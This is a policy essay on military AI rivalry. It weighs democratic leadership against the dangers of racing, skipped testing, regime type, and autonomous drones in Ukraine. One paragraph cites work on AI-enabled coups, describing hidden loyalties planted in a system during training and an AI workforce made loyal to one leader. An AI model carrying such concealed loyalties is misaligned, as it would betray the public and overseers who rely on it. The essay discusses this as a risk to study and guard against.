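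Under that rule, a country with an eight-month lead could spend up to eight months on testing. In practice it would spend less, because it would not know exactly how long its lead was. If its intelligence services estimated the lead at between four months and a year, a government determined to stay first could safely spend only four months on testing. It would then start work on the next system with a smaller lead, unless it developed faster than its rival or the rival also slowed down.

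Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a similar plan for companies, in which the leaders "burn the lead" on safety research. He says they should wait until the last possible moment, when the models they can study most resemble the dangerous ones, but he still calls the plan dangerous. An army has a similar reason to save its time for the final version of a weapon, since tests on a prototype may not carry over. But nothing obliges a leader to use its lead this way, and in formal models of technology races, leaders have mixed incentives to do so. Some of Flournoy's own proposals would also discourage it, such as a new corps of Pentagon buyers whose promotion would depend on how quickly they deliver and expand the use of commercial technology.

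A country can lengthen its lead by working faster, which cuts into its own testing, or by slowing its rival, which does not. Amodei puts more weight on slowing the rival. He would sell China no advanced chips, chipmaking tools or datacentres, and he judges that China is several years behind the United States in making such chips in large numbers. Slowing the rival is the best answer available to the fear that a democracy would pull ahead only by skimping on tests.

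It would also suit Anthropic commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei also wants a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Shultz regards this distillation as a commercial grievance more than a security threat. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and some of Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic as well, including giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

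### Setting standards

Allied governments could spread responsible practices through ordinary purchasing. In 2021, NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, the reduction of bias, and "governability", which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. If the allies wrote that last principle into their contracts, a drone manufacturer hoping to sell to thirty or so armies would probably build an off switch into every drone, because running two production lines costs more. Customers outside the alliance would then get the switch too, even if they hadn't asked for it. An ally that wanted its drones to share data with the other members' drones would also have to buy compatible ones.

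Ethical principles are hard to turn into requirements that engineers can test. "Reliable", for example, means little until someone specifies how many misidentifications a system may make, in how many trials and in what weather. Nurkin and Konaev urged the Pentagon to translate its ethical guidelines into common technical standards and ways of measuring trustworthiness. Flournoy would use procurement for the same purpose, requiring suppliers to disclose where their training data came from and perhaps to meet strict cybersecurity rules. Flournoy expects civilians to benefit too, since the same companies sell to them.

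The allies get this influence more from the size of their market than from the quality of their technology. They need to be good enough that others want to buy from them and connect to them, which is an argument for leading but not for dominating. They have the least influence over the states that worry them most. China's army does not buy from NATO's suppliers, and a third country that dislikes the allies' conditions can look to China for drones or AI models.

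Amodei has described another way for a leader to influence others, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains that it works through competition for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei says this works best for the leading company, though companies that are behind can also do it to some extent, and he admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

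Armies probably would not influence each other like this. A Chinese officer can't turn down the People's Liberation Army for a force with better test procedures, and armies keep secret much of what a rival would need to copy. The mechanism may work among democratic allies, though, because they can share information, recruit from the same companies and embarrass one another.

Supporters propose penalties for rivals. Flournoy wants countries that agree on rules for AI to threaten violators with sanctions, expulsion from international forums and prosecution, as when the United States indicted five Chinese hackers in 2014. In extreme cases, they could respond with military action. Amodei would start with a firm ban on certain abuses within democracies, then use that precedent to build an international taboo. He suggests that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI, and some offensive uses of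 fully autonomous weapons, should in some cases count as crimes against humanity. A coalition would need enough power to impose such penalties on a nuclear-armed state, so the argument about standards starts to require something close to dominance.

### Accountability at home

Supporters of a democratic lead say it differs from an autocratic one because people inside the country can object. If an American targeting program kills a wedding party, reporters can investigate, Congress can hold hearings and cut off funding, and engineers can resign without going to prison. Deterrence, lead time and large markets, by contrast, would serve an autocracy just as well.

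Flournoy argues that safety and speed go together, because after one disastrous failure soldiers would probably stop trusting the software and lawmakers would probably suspend or ban it. The Pentagon therefore has a selfish reason to test carefully. It's a good argument, but it works only if the failure becomes public and someone faces political consequences. Flournoy also wants Congress to let the Pentagon move money between AI programmes more freely, with appropriate notice. That would help the Pentagon drop bad projects quickly, but fixed budgets are one way Congress keeps control.

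Amodei is less confident about these safeguards, some of which he says are already eroding in some democracies. He shares the worry that a government needing few people to operate its military machines could turn its forces on its own citizens. The law also has gaps. He thinks the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so much speech, but AI could transcribe it all and infer most citizens' loyalties.

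Amodei's remedies include a complete ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. His main fear about drone armies is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", and he suggests oversight from branches of government other than the executive. According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy adds limits on domestic autonomous weapons, restrictions on companies that trade in personal data, and a right for citizens to use AI when they deal with the state. Companies are also a check, as when Anthropic argued with the Pentagon over uses of its models that it would not accept.

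Accountability is a reason to prefer a democratic leader but not to want a large lead, because a democracy has the same courts and newspapers in second place as in first. It is also hard to reconcile with dominance. A democracy that merely leads has to consider how capable rivals will react, but a dominant one would be restrained only by its own institutions, and Amodei expects AI to weaken them. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks it.

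### Could a strong coalition provoke the states it wants to steer?

A coalition powerful enough to make China change its behaviour would also be powerful enough to frighten it. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine. The report warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI that matches human abilities, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

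This is the old logic of preventive war. If Chinese leaders think they would have, for example, a 40% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance in five years, once American AI is far ahead, they would rather fight now than later, even if they would prefer not to fight at all. If they also believe that a confrontation is coming anyway, they have a reason to start it. The incentive grows with the expected size and duration of the American lead. The United States provokes China very little by keeping up with it, but a great deal by openly seeking dominance.

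The problem is worse if Amodei is right about nuclear weapons. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would protect democracies from a country with far better AI, which might find missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or blind the satellites that detect launches. A large enough American lead would then threaten China's deterrent in the same way, and Chinese planners could draw that conclusion from his essay.

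China's AI industry shows signs of this distrust, although these are far from being evidence about China's government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to make Liu's own specialism worthless, but sees no choice except to join "the cruel arms race", because other companies would continue anyway. Liu also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it.

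Supporters of democratic leadership reply that weakness is dangerous too. Amodei sees no way to answer autocratic threats except to "match and outclass them militarily". He argues that a Chinese lead would bring the dangers of both accidents and misuse. Projects tied to the Communist Party would, he says, take risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and if they avoided disaster, they could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about those risks, and that American companies' own recent failures cast doubt on how careful they are.

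They also propose to reassure China while competing with it. Flournoy wants Washington to talk to Beijing about AI, as it talked to Moscow about nuclear arms. In September 2026 Amodei combined export controls with an attempt to coordinate on safety, and in November he welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. The offer in *Machines of Loving Grace* to share AI's benefits with countries in return for their support has the same purpose. As more countries accept it, the remaining adversaries should eventually find they would do better to accept it too than to keep competing.

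A coalition that only wants to lead can plausibly reassure its rival. It can promise not to attack, share warnings of accidents and let the rival remain secure in second place for a time. A government that the coalition hopes to replace is much harder to reassure. *The Adolescence of Technology* calls for democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and raises the possibility that autocracy will become unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders who read those passages would have little reason to think cooperating would save them.

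In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes using American strength for a more limited purpose. He wants Washington to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development in order to obtain a deal that restrains both countries. The threat is credible only if the United States has something to withhold, which is a reason to lead. But Salib expects China to reject any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States would have to give up the goal of a permanent lead to get the deal.

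## The case that racing matters more than who leads

The simplest objection to the call for democratic leadership is that if every army would cut corners to win, it matters less which one leads. Other objections need separate answers. Some critics say that talk of a race has already lowered safety standards inside the United States. Others doubt that "autocracy" is a useful category, or that today's democracies will still be democracies when the weapons they are building are retired.

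The critics also disagree with one another. Scharre wants the United States to keep competing in military AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the country should avoid provoking a race, partly because people might lose control of machines much smarter than they are. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West call such dangers speculative and think people who invoke them are helping to weaken military safety.

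### Haste and testing

Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the V-22 Osprey to show that armed forces may press on with a technology they want before they know it is safe. The Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during its development, killing 30 service members. Its developers ran 33 of the 103 tests they had planned of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could.

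Scharre fears that rivalry will put similar pressure on military AI. A general who tests a system fully delays its use by some months. The benefit of that testing is hard to estimate, because nobody knows the accident rate of a technology that is still in development. If he also believes that the enemy will field its version next spring, the delay looks dangerous. The enemy's general reasons the same way. Even careful generals in democracies can face this pressure, and announcing that democracies must develop military AI first adds to it on both sides.

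The Osprey case shows that a democracy's armed forces will skip tests and that people die as a result, but it only partly supports this argument because the pressure came from a budget deadline, not a foreign rival. Scharre draws a closer parallel with business, where companies' hurry to get to market may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots. However, soldiers want weapons they can trust, which creates pressure against rushing.

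A military that spends years on contracts can still cut safety work to save a few weeks. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to operational use, yet it went into production before its first test flight. This point is also the most hopeful part of Scharre's argument, because it means that the Pentagon could field AI sooner by fixing its purchasing, without cutting tests.

The speed of combat is a second danger, and better testing would not remove it. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors built "Terminators" that decided faster than humans and machines working together, even if they decided badly. Each side might then automate more to keep up, until leaders could no longer stop a war their own forces were fighting. Scharre compares this with flash crashes, in which automated trading makes prices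 swing sharply within moments. Regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange, but armies at war have no such regulator. A democracy that led in military AI could make this loss of control more likely, even if it tested its fast weapons thoroughly.

### A belief that can make itself true

Scharre also objects to the phrase "arms race". One definition, from the scholar Michael Wallace, requires military budgets to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year when 4 or 5% is usual. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent only $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre advises governments to drop the phrase because it may encourage other states to take shortcuts. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) had already warned that talk of an arms race creates new risks.

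Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the same distinction in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which considers the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of a real race. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the story of the United States and China competing to dominate the world through AI started out as "a fiction" and in important respects still is one. His point is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the best humans.)

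A false belief that Beijing is sprinting can become true. Washington acts on the belief by cutting regulation and announcing that it intends to dominate. Officials in Beijing who wanted slower, safer development then lose the argument, and China speeds up, which seems to confirm what Washington believed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the new American AI plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

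Governments can misjudge AI more easily than battleships because they can't count it. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could each overrate their own systems and go to war expecting to win. Fear of a surprise attack could also make both quick to shoot in a crisis, even if such an attack was technically impossible.

Some people who say America is in an AI race with China profit from saying so. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. Scale AI and Palantir, which lobbied for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, won large defence contracts in the same period. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the domestic result of the race narrative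 as a "deregulation sacrifice".

But the rivalry has a basis beyond what American companies say about it. The alarm in Washington began in 2017, after China's State Council published its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The DeepSeek researcher who wrote of a "cruel arms race" clearly thinks one exists. The evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI is much stronger than the evidence against Chinese military competition. The Shanghai remark is a single anecdote that illustrates how the feedback might work, but it doesn't show that American statements have changed any Chinese weapons programme.

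### How Chinese officials and scholars describe it

Chinese economic planners mostly describe AI as a tool for growth. In the state newspaper People's Daily, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI also sounds more modest than the English one, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

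Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power either, which a state-led push for AGI on the American model would require. That is better evidence than any choice of words, because China could not fake it without holding back its own AGI effort. But the lack of pooling could also reflect a shortage of chips, and China's restraint might then end once it has enough of them.

Chinese scholars also see competition in AI, sometimes in debates that Western writers treat as purely about safety. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), a Tsinghua University article first published in China Daily, argues that defining AI's risks has itself become a contest between states. In Dong's account, Americans stress existential danger from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it, while Europeans stress ethics,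 where they have regulatory expertise. China calls AI safety "a global public good" that a few nations should not monopolise, and Dong says openly that this challenges Western dominance. Dong doubts that one global agreement is achievable and would rather let different systems of governance compete and learn from each other.

On this view, a plan for democracies to lead on responsible military AI looks like a bid for power, and Beijing might reject a sensible testing rule because democracies wrote it.

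None of these sources describes the plans of the People's Liberation Army, but some Chinese military writers have discussed a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites one of them, Chen Hanghui of an army academy in Nanjing. Chen's worry resembles Robert Work's, though Work was describing what the other side might do.

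### What counts as safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that racing does damage inside the United States. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* starts with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which matched the risks people accept in daily life and didn't depend on how far ahead the Soviet Union was.

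Starr distinguished two ways of counting harm. One adds up the expected harm to society. The other gives extra weight to harm that falls heavily on one person, so that disabling somebody for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. He thought democracies used a mixture of the two, while autocracies and military organisations relied too much on the first. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate a risk and let the public's representatives decide whether to accept it.

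A hypothetical example shows why the choice matters in a race. Planners believe that fielding a targeting program now, without another year of tests, would lower the chance of losing a war by one percentage point, and that defeat would kill 200,000 people. By the first method, early fielding saves 2,000 lives on average, so the planners could tolerate almost 2,000 accidental deaths. If someone persuades them that the rival is closer and that early fielding would lower the chance of defeat by three points, they could tolerate almost 6,000. They would accept more deaths from a program that is no safer, because of an estimate about the race that nobody outside the government can check and that may come from the company selling the program.

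Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a democracy that races in this way adopts the autocratic standards it says it is resisting. They add that unreliable software would give China more weaknesses to exploit, so the policy could fail even at its own aim. The comparison with autocracy is a little unfair, since Starr says armies everywhere tend to count harm this way. Even before the present urgency, a 2019 RAND review quoted by Scharre found the Pentagon's test methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of AI. Restoring the old thresholds would not be enough without tests that could show whether a system meets them.

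### Which autocracy?

The political scientist Jessica Weeks has the best evidence that dictatorships differ in ways that matter for war. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) classifies them by whether regime insiders can punish or remove the leader, and whether civilians or soldiers are in charge. In what Weeks calls a machine, a civilian leader answers to civilian elites. In a junta, an officer answers to other officers. Bosses (civilian) and strongmen (military) are personalist rulers who answer to nobody. Weeks built new measures of these types and used them to compare how readily different governments start international conflicts.

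Weeks's 2014 book, reviewed by Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, found that civilian regimes with powerful elites ("machines") were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Personalist dictators, whether civilian ("bosses") or military ("strongmen"), were significantly more likely than democracies or machines to start disputes in which one state threatens or uses force against another. They were also more likely to lose the wars they entered and to stay in power afterwards.

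That last result bears most directly on military AI. A leader whose colleagues would remove him after a disaster has a reason to check that a weapon works. A ruler who can stay in power after losing a war can certainly do so after his drones attack the wrong village, so he has less reason to check. If this reasoning is right, the greatest risk comes from states whose leaders nobody can remove, and a party regime may be closer to a democracy than to North Korea.

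Weeks generally counts China after 1976 as a machine, a regime whose leader answers to other party leaders. Reiter infers that China should be unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea, which is very different from how supporters of democratic leadership describe it. But China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018. If Xi Jinping no longer answers to other party leaders, the same research predicts a more dangerous China.

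Downes objects that Weeks assumes civilian control of the army. He cites Imperial Japan, Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II and Egypt before the 1967 war as counterexamples. In such states, officers may threaten a cautious leader or commit the country to a fight without clear approval. Another reviewer, Alex Weisiger, suggests that something else, such as communist ideology, might explain part of the pattern. Downes's point matters more here, because an army that can start a war without permission could presumably also loosen the limits on its own weapons.

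The research measures who starts conflicts, so applying it to accidents means assuming that the same factors predict poor software testing. It is even weaker evidence about misuse, because a committee of party elders may restrain a leader from invading a neighbour and still approve of his repression of a minority at home.

### Armies that outlast governments

A weapon can stay in service much longer than the government that ordered it. The F-35's development alone took 25 years and spanned several American presidencies. Reiter notes that Russia became more democratic in the 1990s and less so in the 2000s. Putin inherited its nuclear arsenal when he became president. If a democracy had a 1% chance each year of becoming an autocracy, a figure invented for illustration, the chance over 30 years would be about 26%.

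Conventional forces include people who might refuse to help with a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves. They also considered the dangers of somebody hiding loyalties in a system during training and of a few people having sole access to the most capable models. A race makes both of these dangers harder to prevent, because governments in a hurry skip inspections and governments that fear spies limit how many people may see inside a project.

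This argument is a stronger objection to some kinds of force than to leading. A democracy in second place with an army of obedient machines faces the same risk of a coup. A democracy could also lead in missile defence or logistics at much less risk to itself.

### If rivals will build it anyway

Supporters of democratic leadership answer most of this by arguing that China and Russia want military AI for their own reasons, so a democracy that holds back changes only who is first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes their conclusion, reports that Altman and Amodei make a similar argument about AGI, saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies building it before authoritarian states do. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest wins.

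The reply is a strong objection to asking democracies to stop building military AI, but few of these critics ask for that. Scharre compares military AI with nuclear weapons and cyberspace, where admitting the risks never meant disarming unilaterally. He wants the United States to spend visibly on testing so that other countries can see it values safe systems. The reply counts against his proposal only if testing takes so long that the United States loses its lead. It does not answer Weeks's findings or the danger of a coup.

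The case for democratic leadership also assumes that rivals would build just as fast whatever the United States did. American restraint would do little to slow China if most of China's pace comes from its own plans. But if much of that pace is a reaction to American moves, restraint could slow both sides, and a drive to lead could speed China up enough to erase the extra time the lead was supposed to provide.

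Evidence could settle some of this disagreement. If Chinese procurement and test schedules follow the five-year plans and barely change after American announcements, the supporters are right about China's motives. If the schedules shorten after new export controls or American talk of dominance, the critics are right. Researchers should also check whether Pentagon programmes that have a Chinese competitor skip more tests than those that don't.

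Accident records would also help, because the two views predict different patterns. If regime type drives accidents, autocracies should have more of them than democracies under equal pressure, and personalist regimes perhaps the most. If racing drives them, a country should have more accidents as its rivalry intensifies, whoever governs it. Both effects could exist, and researchers would then have to compare their sizes. Armies keep most of these records secret, but the American government's auditors counted the tests that the Osprey programme skipped, and they could do the same for AI.

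## Do autocracies hand decisions to machines sooner?

Evidence from the war in Ukraine is mixed on whether autocracies automate weapons sooner than democracies. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and Ukrainian investigators believe that software on board had picked its target. But Ukraine has tested weapons of the same kind, and may have used them first.

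### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a small Russian attack aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that, once close, it selected its exact target on its own, most likely the propane tanks.

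The drone failed to get round a building, crashed into a wall and exploded before reaching them. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The drone's computer seems to have handled both navigation and targeting. It navigated by comparing the view from its camera with stored images of the terrain, so it needed no radio signal that a jammer could block. It then searched for objects that its software was trained to recognise and attacked them. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Nobody has suggested that it could check whether people were near those objects.

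Investigators had several reasons to think no human was steering. The drones had cameras but no antennas. This one was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Recovered drones contained the Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images and read code that, they say, showed what the drone had been trained to attack.

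Most of these clues don't establish that the drone selected its own target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, and a Jetson might only match landmarks. Only the code shows that the drone selected a target, and only Ukrainian officials have described the code. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the minicomputers were its product, but photographs can't show what software ran on them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian exile outlet's summary of the findings, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the New York Times article, whose reporters had seen two other drones.

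Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious interest in the story, but the claim that Russia was using such drones in the city predates the deaths. Three days before the strike, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) relayed a warning from a Ukrainian drone specialist known as "Flash" that Russian forces were using autonomous Molniyas there in large numbers. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May.

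Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, described the deaths as the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both descriptions cover only Russia, so they don't establish that it was the first country to use such a weapon.

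People also made more of the decisions than the phrase "killer robot" implies. They chose the petrol station, and local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Hitting the wall was an accident, but sending a bomb to the station was misuse by the people who sent it, unless the station was serving Ukrainian forces in a way that made it a lawful target.

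### Ukraine's own tests

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test that supposedly took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in eastern Ukraine. Ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. If the test happened, Ukraine carried it out two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike.

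The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine fields no system that can select and engage targets without a human, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since given an account that fits badly with that position. He told Kramer (2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*) that Ukraine had tested a drone in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea that chose its own targets and had no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had not mass-produced it. Nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. Fedorov is an enthusiast for such weapons, but his statement is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's because he recently headed the ministry and was in a position to know.

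In most Ukrainian crews, people probably still decide whether to attack, as Ukrainian soldiers say in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). Both armies commonly use AI for the "last mile", in which software completes the attack after a pilot has picked the target. Ukrainian units had adopted such drones by the start of 2026 because they keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026).

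Russia had also automated more than the last mile of a drone's flight before the summer of 2026, if Ukrainian military intelligence is right. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* covers the agency's findings on the V2U, a Russian drone used near the city of Sumy that reportedly selects targets by image recognition. The drone ran on a Chinese-built minicomputer with an Nvidia processor.

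A democracy (though it has postponed elections under martial law) and a personalist regime reached roughly the same capability within about two years of each other, and it is uncertain which did so first. More precise dates will be hard to establish, because an army can make a drone it already owns autonomous with a software update, and a drone without a data link leaves no operator's log and often no video.

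The Russia-Ukraine war gives both armies the same reasons to automate. A radio-controlled drone depends on its link and its pilot, so each side jams the other's links and hunts its pilots. A fibre-optic cable prevents jamming, but the drone still needs a pilot. A drone with software that finds its own target needs neither a link nor a pilot. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that these incentives will lead machines to replace human targeting completely.

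Fedorov's own reason is to save soldiers' lives. In *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026), he calls autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and says that countries possessing them will be protected. His army is outnumbered, and elected leaders answer to the families of the dead. Horowitz argued that autocrats may want machines because they distrust their soldiers, but a democracy can also want them because it values its soldiers. Much of the resistance to Fedorov's plans had come from generals, but the public seemed to agree with him. When President Zelensky dismissed him, 72% of Ukrainians in one poll opposed the decision.

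Fighting also produces data that a peacetime army can't easily get. Ukraine has more than five million annotated battlefield videos, and it lets companies from allied countries use them to train AI models on condition that it receives the models. Ukraine's democratic partners can therefore learn from the war too.

### Earlier weapons

Democracies fielded several of the older weapons that can attack without a person approving each target. The US Navy introduced Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for ships, in 1980. It has an automatic mode that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, because a sailor might have only seconds to react. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around the end of the 1980s, circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then dives onto the transmitter without anyone having to approve that target. Israel sold some Harpys to China in the 1990s.

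These weapons are simpler, and so more predictable, than a drone that interprets camera images. Phalanx detects fast objects coming towards the ship, and Harpy detects certain radio emissions. A definition limited to machine learning would leave both out.

Turkey's Kargu-2, a small drone, is closer to the drones in Ukraine. In a March 2021 report, United Nations experts wrote that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used it against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. They described weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. But they did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and its manufacturer has said an operator must authorise an attack.

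Turkey is hard to classify too. Its opposition wins important elections, but many scholars regard President Erdoğan's government as autocratic because the elections are so unfair. If the Libyan attack was autonomous, whether an autocracy supplied the weapon depends partly on how Turkey is classified.

American forces now use AI much more widely to find targets than to attack them without approval. Small Wars Journal reports that AI-assisted targeting was used in the Iran war, and that under current American concepts a human still makes the final decision to engage. There is therefore a strong case that democracies were the first to adopt decision-support systems, whether or not they were also first with autonomous weapons.

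### Who acquires armed drones

Armed drones allow a comparison across many countries, although humans have piloted most of the drones in these statistics. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) found that only three countries, all democracies, had armed drones before 2011 (the United States, Britain and Israel). Another 18 countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019.

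*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017), an earlier study of the causes of this spread, used the first systematic dataset on the subject. It found that both democracies and autocracies were more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that mixed the two. This counts against any theory in which only autocracies have a special motive to develop them.

In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) extended the work with a new dataset covering 1994 to 2019. By following countries over time, they could separate the effect of regime type from other causes, such as terrorism, and see whether that effect changed. From 1994 to 2010, regime type had no significant effect. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, regardless of the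 threats they faced.

The researchers attribute the change to China's exports of armed drones, which began around 2011. The United States had sold armed drones to very few countries, partly because it applied an international agreement on missile exports that China had not joined. Governments that could not buy American drones now had another supplier, and many of these governments were autocracies.

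This explanation is about supply. If autocrats had wanted drones because they feared disloyal pilots, they should have shown more interest than democracies before 2011 too. The finding doesn't rule that motive out, since a government may not try to buy what nobody will sell it. With only three owners before 2011, a modest effect could also have gone undetected.

The dates are better evidence than the regression of who moves first. Democracies led, and within a decade of the first American drone strikes an autocracy was selling the technology to others. Autocracies followed quickly once they had a supplier. The data are much weaker evidence of whether they would let a drone choose whom to kill.

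### Perimeter and Poseidon

The strongest case that autocracies hand decisions to machines sooner comes from nuclear weapons. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an American attack had killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman tells its history in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

Soviet leaders would have switched Perimeter on in a crisis. Its sensors would then measure light, radiation and ground shaking to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether the links to the military command still worked. If it detected explosions and the commanders had gone silent, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

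Perimeter's designers considered removing the officers but decided against it. Machines would have determined whether the country was under attack and its command destroyed, but officers would still have had to carry out the launch. Perimeter also followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, which makes it a distant precursor of today's AI.

Horowitz's theory about autocrats who distrust their officers could explain part of this. But fear of losing the second strike (the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack) explains it at least as well. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicts that states with that fear will be the most likely to accept risky automation.

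Suppose an automatic system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a mistaken launch during a crisis. A government that is 99% sure it could retaliate without the system gains almost nothing by taking that risk, but one that puts its chances at 50% may believe the system is what deters an attack. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s were closer to the second position because they feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes.

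The system could also have made them more patient, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Horowitz and colleagues accept that automation can give leaders more time in a crisis this way, though it can also make a warning system harder for its operators to understand.

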